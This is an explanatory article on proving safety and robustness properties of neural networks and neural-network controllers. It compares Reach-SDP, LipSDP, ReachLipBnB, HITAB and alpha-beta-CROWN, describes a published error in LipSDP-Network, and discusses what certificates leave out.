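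In *Reach-SDP*, Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020) tracked reachable sets over several steps. They believed it was the first convex-optimization method to do this for a control loop containing a neural network. Their simpler system was a point moving on a line, described by its position and velocity, with a controller that had layers of 10 and 5 neurons. They proved that if the point started at any position between 2.5 and 3, with a velocity of at most 0.25 in either direction, it would be within 0.25 of the origin after six steps and would not exceed its speed limit on the way.

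Their larger example was a simulated quadrotor with six state variables and a network with two layers of 32 neurons. The quadrotor started about 30 centimeters from a boundary, flying toward it at 0.95 meters per second. Hu and colleagues enclosed its possible states in ellipsoids, because good directions for the faces of a polytope are hard to choose in six dimensions. They proved that from every state in a small starting set, the quadrotor would stay clear of the boundary and reach a target region one second later. The network's commands could exceed the motors' limits, so they added two layers of ReLU neurons to cap the commands, which let the same proof cover the capping.

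Hu and colleagues gave no run times for their method, Reach-SDP, but Everett later found that it took 42.57 seconds on the point-on-a-line system, with a controller that had two layers of 5 neurons each. He scored each method by how much larger its computed rectangle was than the smallest rectangle containing a sample of simulated states, so a perfect fit would score zero. Reach-SDP scored 207, while two methods that bounded the network separately from the system scored above 70,000.

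A faster method has since overtaken Reach-SDP on this system. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) bounds the network's output above and below with two linear functions, which leaves only easy linear programs to solve. In Everett's comparison, this took 0.017 seconds but scored 1,590. When he split the starting set into 16 pieces and bounded each one separately, it took 0.263 seconds and scored 34, making it both faster and tighter than Reach-SDP. Splitting the starting set also improved Reach-SDP's score, to 12, but the calculation then took more than 11 minutes.

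## What do the guarantees cost, and what do they leave out?

Proving something about a neural network takes a lot of computation, and the guarantee is often weaker than what is true of the network, as Fazlyab and colleagues acknowledge in their 2021 tutorial. They consider exact methods practical for small networks and small sets of inputs but do not expect them to scale to large problems. Incomplete methods may fail to prove a specification that is true. Of the incomplete methods in the tutorial, linear programs need the least computation, but they can still take too long on small convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition. Their bounds also become loose when the network or the input set is large. Semidefinite programs (SDPs) give tighter bounds but need more computation. The tutorial covers only fully connected networks, in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron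 in the next, and it does not settle how to define robustness.

### The price of a loose bound

Conservatism is the gap between what a method can prove and what is true. In the earlier camera example, a Lipschitz bound of 50 instead of 10 cuts the certified radius from 0.14 to 0.028. The network is just as robust, but if camera noise can shift the image by 0.1, the engineer no longer has a proof that the label will stay the same.

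A loose bound can also make the proof fail entirely. The loop $x_{t+1}=0.5x_t+f(x_t)$, with $f(x)/x$ between $-0.3$ and $0.2$, is stable, but a solver that can prove only an upper limit of 0.6 on that ratio can't certify it, because $0.5+0.6$ exceeds 1. The proof needs a limit below 0.5, so tightening it from 0.6 to 0.55 wouldn't help.

These errors are all on the safe side, but they can leave an engineer without a proof for a controller that is safe. The engineer then has to retrain the controller, restrict where it operates or use more computation, and may end up rejecting it.

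### Faster bounds on the Lipschitz constant

The simplest way to bound a network's Lipschitz constant is to multiply together the largest factors by which its layers can magnify a change. This takes almost no time, but ten layers that can each double a change get a bound of 1,024, even if no input makes them all double it at once. In *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) developed LipSDP to get tighter bounds with a manageable amount of computation. The user chooses how many multipliers the solver may vary. LipSDP-Network has one for every neuron and every pair of neurons. LipSDP-Neuron drops the pairs, and LipSDP-Layer uses a single multiplier for all the neurons in a layer, which is faster but gives looser bounds.

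For a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds and LipSDP-Layer took 3. With 3,000 neurons, they took 735 and 473 seconds. LipSDP-Neuron took about 140 times as long for six times as many neurons.

Fazlyab and colleagues handled a network of 500 layers and 50,000 neurons by splitting it into blocks of five layers, bounding each block and multiplying the bounds. This took about 12 minutes with LipSDP-Neuron and about 4 with LipSDP-Layer. But multiplying brings back some of the looseness that the SDP was meant to remove. If each of the 100 block bounds is 5 percent too high, their product is about 130 times too high. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still reports "severe scalability issues" with LipSDP on the deep and wide networks that people use in practice.

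### An error in a published guarantee

LipSDP-Network, the variant that couples pairs of neurons, was also wrong. In *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) built a network with two hidden neurons that closely follows one arch of the cosine curve, so its true Lipschitz constant is about 1. LipSDP-Network accepts any positive number, however small, as an upper bound on this network's constant. An engineer could have used it to certify that the network's output hardly changes with its input.

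The mistake lies in a lemma about two runs of the same network. For ReLU neurons, the lemma lets the solver assume that any two of them satisfy

$$(\Delta x_1-\Delta x_2)(\Delta y_1-\Delta y_2)\ \ge\ (\Delta y_1-\Delta y_2)^2,$$

where $\Delta x_i$ and $\Delta y_i$ are the changes in neuron $i$'s input and output from one run to the other. Pauli and colleagues' counterexample has one input rising from $-1.5$ to 0 and the other from 0 to 1. The first neuron's output stays at zero while the second's rises by 1. The left side is then $0.5\times(-1)=-0.5$ and the right side is 1, so the inequality fails.

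Comparing two neurons within a single run is sound because both apply the same function. The comparison is unsound between runs because the neurons can start at different points on the curve, where the slopes differ. DeepSDP links neurons within one run, so the counterexample does not affect it. LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer, which produced the run times above, also remain valid. Fazlyab's later papers state the theorem without the coupling, as does *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025), which gives the counterexamples as the reason.

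Anyone can check the multipliers, but doing so would not have exposed this error, because the multipliers did satisfy the matrix inequality. The inequality itself was based on a false statement about neurons. Anyone who relies on a certificate therefore has to trust the theorem behind the method as well as the software.

### Splitting the set of inputs

A loose bound gets tighter on a smaller set of inputs. *ReachLipBnB* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2022) computes a Lipschitz bound once, evaluates the network at the center of a box of inputs, and adds the most that the output could change between the center and a corner. If the total is too high, it splits the box and repeats the calculation on each piece, discarding any piece that provably does not contain the worst case.

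In the steering example, the limit is three degrees and the angle changes by at most one degree per centimeter. Suppose the angle is 2.4 degrees at 20 centimeters, the middle of the range. The bound for the whole range is then 3.4 degrees, which is too high to prove that the angle stays within the limit. Splitting the range in half puts the new centers at 19.5 and 20.5 centimeters. If the angles there are 2.3 and 2.6 degrees, the bounds are 2.8 and 3.1, which proves only the lower half. Splitting the upper half, with angles of 2.5 and 2.7 degrees at its new centers, gives bounds of 2.75 and 2.95 and completes the proof after five evaluations of the network.

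Enough splitting brings the gap between the bound and the true worst case below any tolerance the user sets. On the point-on-a-line system, bounding five steps took 1.0 second at a tolerance of 0.1 and 1.5 seconds at 0.001, while Reach-SDP took 2.0 seconds. Entesari and colleagues also followed a simulated quadrotor for 1.2 seconds, starting from a box of positions measuring 2 by 10 by 5 centimeters, with its velocity known almost exactly.

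The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving every side of a box once gives 64 pieces for the quadrotor's six state variables, but about $10^{236}$ for an image of 28 by 28 pixels. Entesari and colleagues therefore aim their method at networks with few inputs.

Better information about each piece reduces the number of pieces needed. In their 2026 paper, Entesari and Fazlyab bound a smooth network's output within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a point in three ways:

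$$f+L\varepsilon,\qquad f+g\varepsilon+\tfrac12L_1\varepsilon^2,\qquad f+g\varepsilon+\tfrac12\lambda\varepsilon^2+\tfrac16L_2\varepsilon^3.$$

Here $f$ is the output at the point, $L$ is the Lipschitz constant, and $g$ is the size of the gradient, which measures how steep the network is there. The gradient can change at a rate of at most $L_1$. The Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, describes the curvature. $\lambda$ is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue at the point, or zero if that eigenvalue is negative. The Hessian can change at a rate of at most $L_2$.

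Suppose $\varepsilon=0.1$, $f=0$, $L=10$, $g=2$, $L_1=20$, $\lambda=5$ and $L_2=60$. The Lipschitz constant alone gives a bound of 1.0, because it allows for the output rising at its steepest possible rate over the whole distance. Using the gradient lowers the bound to $0.2+0.1=0.3$, and adding the Hessian lowers it to $0.2+0.025+0.01=0.235$. If the safety limit is 0.5, only the two bounds that use the gradient prove that the output stays within it. Over longer distances, these two bounds can be looser than the Lipschitz bound, because their correction terms grow with the square and the cube of the distance. With $\varepsilon=1$ and the other values unchanged, the three bounds are 10, 12 and 14.5. The method, HITAB, uses the lowest of the three.

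Entesari and Fazlyab compared HITAB with an earlier method from Fazlyab's group on one second of simulated quadrotor flight. The earlier method used the gradient at each point but not the Hessian. At a tolerance of 0.01, HITAB needed 120,000 pieces instead of 908,000, and 109 seconds instead of 320. At 0.001, it needed about a quarter as many pieces as the earlier method but took almost as long (531 seconds instead of 555), because each piece took over three times as long. The tests ran on an ordinary processor, and Entesari and Fazlyab expect graphics processors to speed HITAB up substantially.

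### Training networks that are easier to certify

Engineers can also train a network so that its robustness is easier to prove. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to image classifiers. For each correctly labeled image, the method takes the gap between the right label's score and each wrong label's score, and divides it by a bound on how fast that gap can change. The smallest result is a certified radius. Training penalizes a small radius, which pushes the network toward wider gaps and lower sensitivity.

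The training needs new Lipschitz bounds each time the network changes, and Fazlyab and colleagues say SDP methods are restricted to small models. Their faster replacement, LipLT, separates the average slope of each activation function from the rest. For a layer that outputs $x-\max(0,x)$, the crude bound adds the steepest slopes of the two terms and gets 2. LipLT rewrites $\max(0,x)$ as $x/2+|x|/2$, so the layer's output becomes $x/2-|x|/2$. Each term now has a slope of at most ½ in size, so the bound is 1, which is the true value. LipLT is less accurate than LipSDP but works on much larger models, and Fazlyab and colleagues report competitive results on the standard image datasets MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet.

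Making a network robust in this way can reduce its accuracy, because a network whose output can't change quickly may fit the data less well. Pauli and colleagues note that the fit generally worsens as the permitted Lipschitz constant falls. In the 2019 LipSDP experiments, accuracy on test images also fell as Fazlyab and colleagues trained networks to withstand larger changes to their inputs.

### How far verification scales now

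In their 2026 tutorial on the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN, Li and colleagues argue that SDPs and exact solvers scale poorly because they make limited use of GPUs. Alpha-beta-CROWN bounds each nonlinear step of a network between two linear functions and works backward from the output to the input. One pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, and a GPU can process tens of thousands of pieces of the input set at once.

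The program first searches for a counterexample, then tries to prove the specification with a single bound, and splits the input set only if both attempts fail. With unlimited time, splitting is meant to determine whether the specification holds. In practice the user sets a time limit, and the program returns an inconclusive result if time runs out, so even a complete method can leave a true specification unproved.

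Alpha-beta-CROWN also accepts convolutional layers, and Li and colleagues mention transformers, the type of network behind large language models, among the structures it can represent. The field is therefore no longer limited to fully connected networks, as the 2021 tutorial was. But a verifier that can load a large network may still not finish a proof.

Speed claims are hard to compare when each group uses its own networks and computers. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, runs all the programs on standard hardware with standard file formats. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks and had to finalize their settings before the organizers published the final tests. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification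 of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the goal of the latest round as an objective comparison of scalability and speed.

VNN-COMP concentrates on networks in isolation, whereas Fazlyab's argument is mainly about closed loops. Sasaki (2026) describes a separate competition for closed loops, in which four tools took part this year. Progress on closed loops is harder to see in Fazlyab's own work, where the bounds became tighter but the controller did not get bigger. The largest closed-loop example in Reach-SDP (2020), ReachLipBnB (2022) and HITAB (2026) was a quadrotor with six state variables and a controller with 64 hidden neurons.

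### What the specification leaves out

Even a perfect verifier can prove only that a network meets its written specification. The camera network's certificate shows that small changes to an image don't change its label, and it would still hold if the network had labeled an obstacle "clear road". The usual measure of change also poorly reflects what matters on a road. If a cloud darkens 10,000 pixels by a tenth of the scale from black to white, any driver would still see the same road, but the image moves a distance of 10, about 70 times the certified radius of 0.14.

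Checks while the car is driving can help with part of this. Fazlyab and colleagues point out in the LipSDP paper that a global Lipschitz bound does not depend on the choice of test data, so it also holds for images that nobody tested. The car can therefore calculate a certified radius for each new camera image and slow down when that radius is smaller than the expected noise. This would catch labels that are close to changing, but it would miss a confident mistake.

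A controller can also allow for uncertain measurements when it chooses an action. The 2021 tutorial describes a method in which a network scores each possible action, a verifier computes a lower bound on each score across the states the system might really be in, and the controller picks the action with the highest lower bound. Suppose that in a car's measured state, keeping speed scores 9 and braking scores 7, but in other states the car might be in, keeping speed could score as low as 2 and braking no lower than 6. The controller then brakes. Fazlyab and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that this method can recover much of the performance lost to sensor noise or attacks. It still depends on the network's scores being right, which the verifier does not check.

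### What the model of the machine leaves out

A proof about a closed loop also depends on the equations for the machine. The 2021 tutorial assumes a linear, time-invariant system, so doubling the state and the command doubles the response, and the machine behaves the same way tomorrow as today. A car on worn tires does not fit this description well. Suppose the factor 0.5 in the scalar loop describes a dry road and ice raises it to 0.9. The state could then grow by a tenth at each step, since $f(x)/x$ can be as high as 0.2. The certificate would still be correct for the original equation but would no longer apply to the car.

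Control engineers' standard answer is to prove the property for a whole range of models. If the factor is anywhere between 0.4 and 0.7, each step multiplies the state by a number between 0.1 and 0.9, so the loop is stable throughout the range. Yin and colleagues' proofs already allowed for some modeling errors in 2020. Li and colleagues object that many verification methods depend on special assumptions about the system, and their own verifier handles nonlinear machines and disturbances with a known limit.

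A proof can allow for disturbances. Suppose the Lyapunov function $V$ falls by at least 20 percent at each step, except that a gust of wind can add up to 0.1. If $V$ is at most 0.5 now, it is at most $0.8\times0.5+0.1=0.5$ at the next step, so it never exceeds 0.5 under any sequence of gusts within that limit. The engineer still has to justify the limit with measurements, and a higher, more cautious limit makes the proof harder to find.

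With the safety filters in Drgoňa and colleagues' 2025 tutorial, the proof can be about the filter rather than the network. One kind of filter uses a barrier function $h$, which measures how far the car is from danger. The filter lets $h$ fall no faster than $\alpha h$, where $\alpha$ is a fixed rate. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 per second, a car 40 centimeters from the line may approach it at up to 20 centimeters per second, and a car 10 centimeters away at up to 5. Li and colleagues show how to verify in advance that the car always has a permitted command that obeys such a rule.

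The steering network can be any size, because this proof does not involve it. But the proof does require a model of the car and a correct measurement of the distance to the line. A monitor can compare the car's actual movement with the model's prediction and switch to a slower backup controller when the two disagree, provided the backup can still keep the car safe from there. If a second neural network estimates the distance from the camera image and misjudges where the line is, the filter will enforce its rule in the wrong place.
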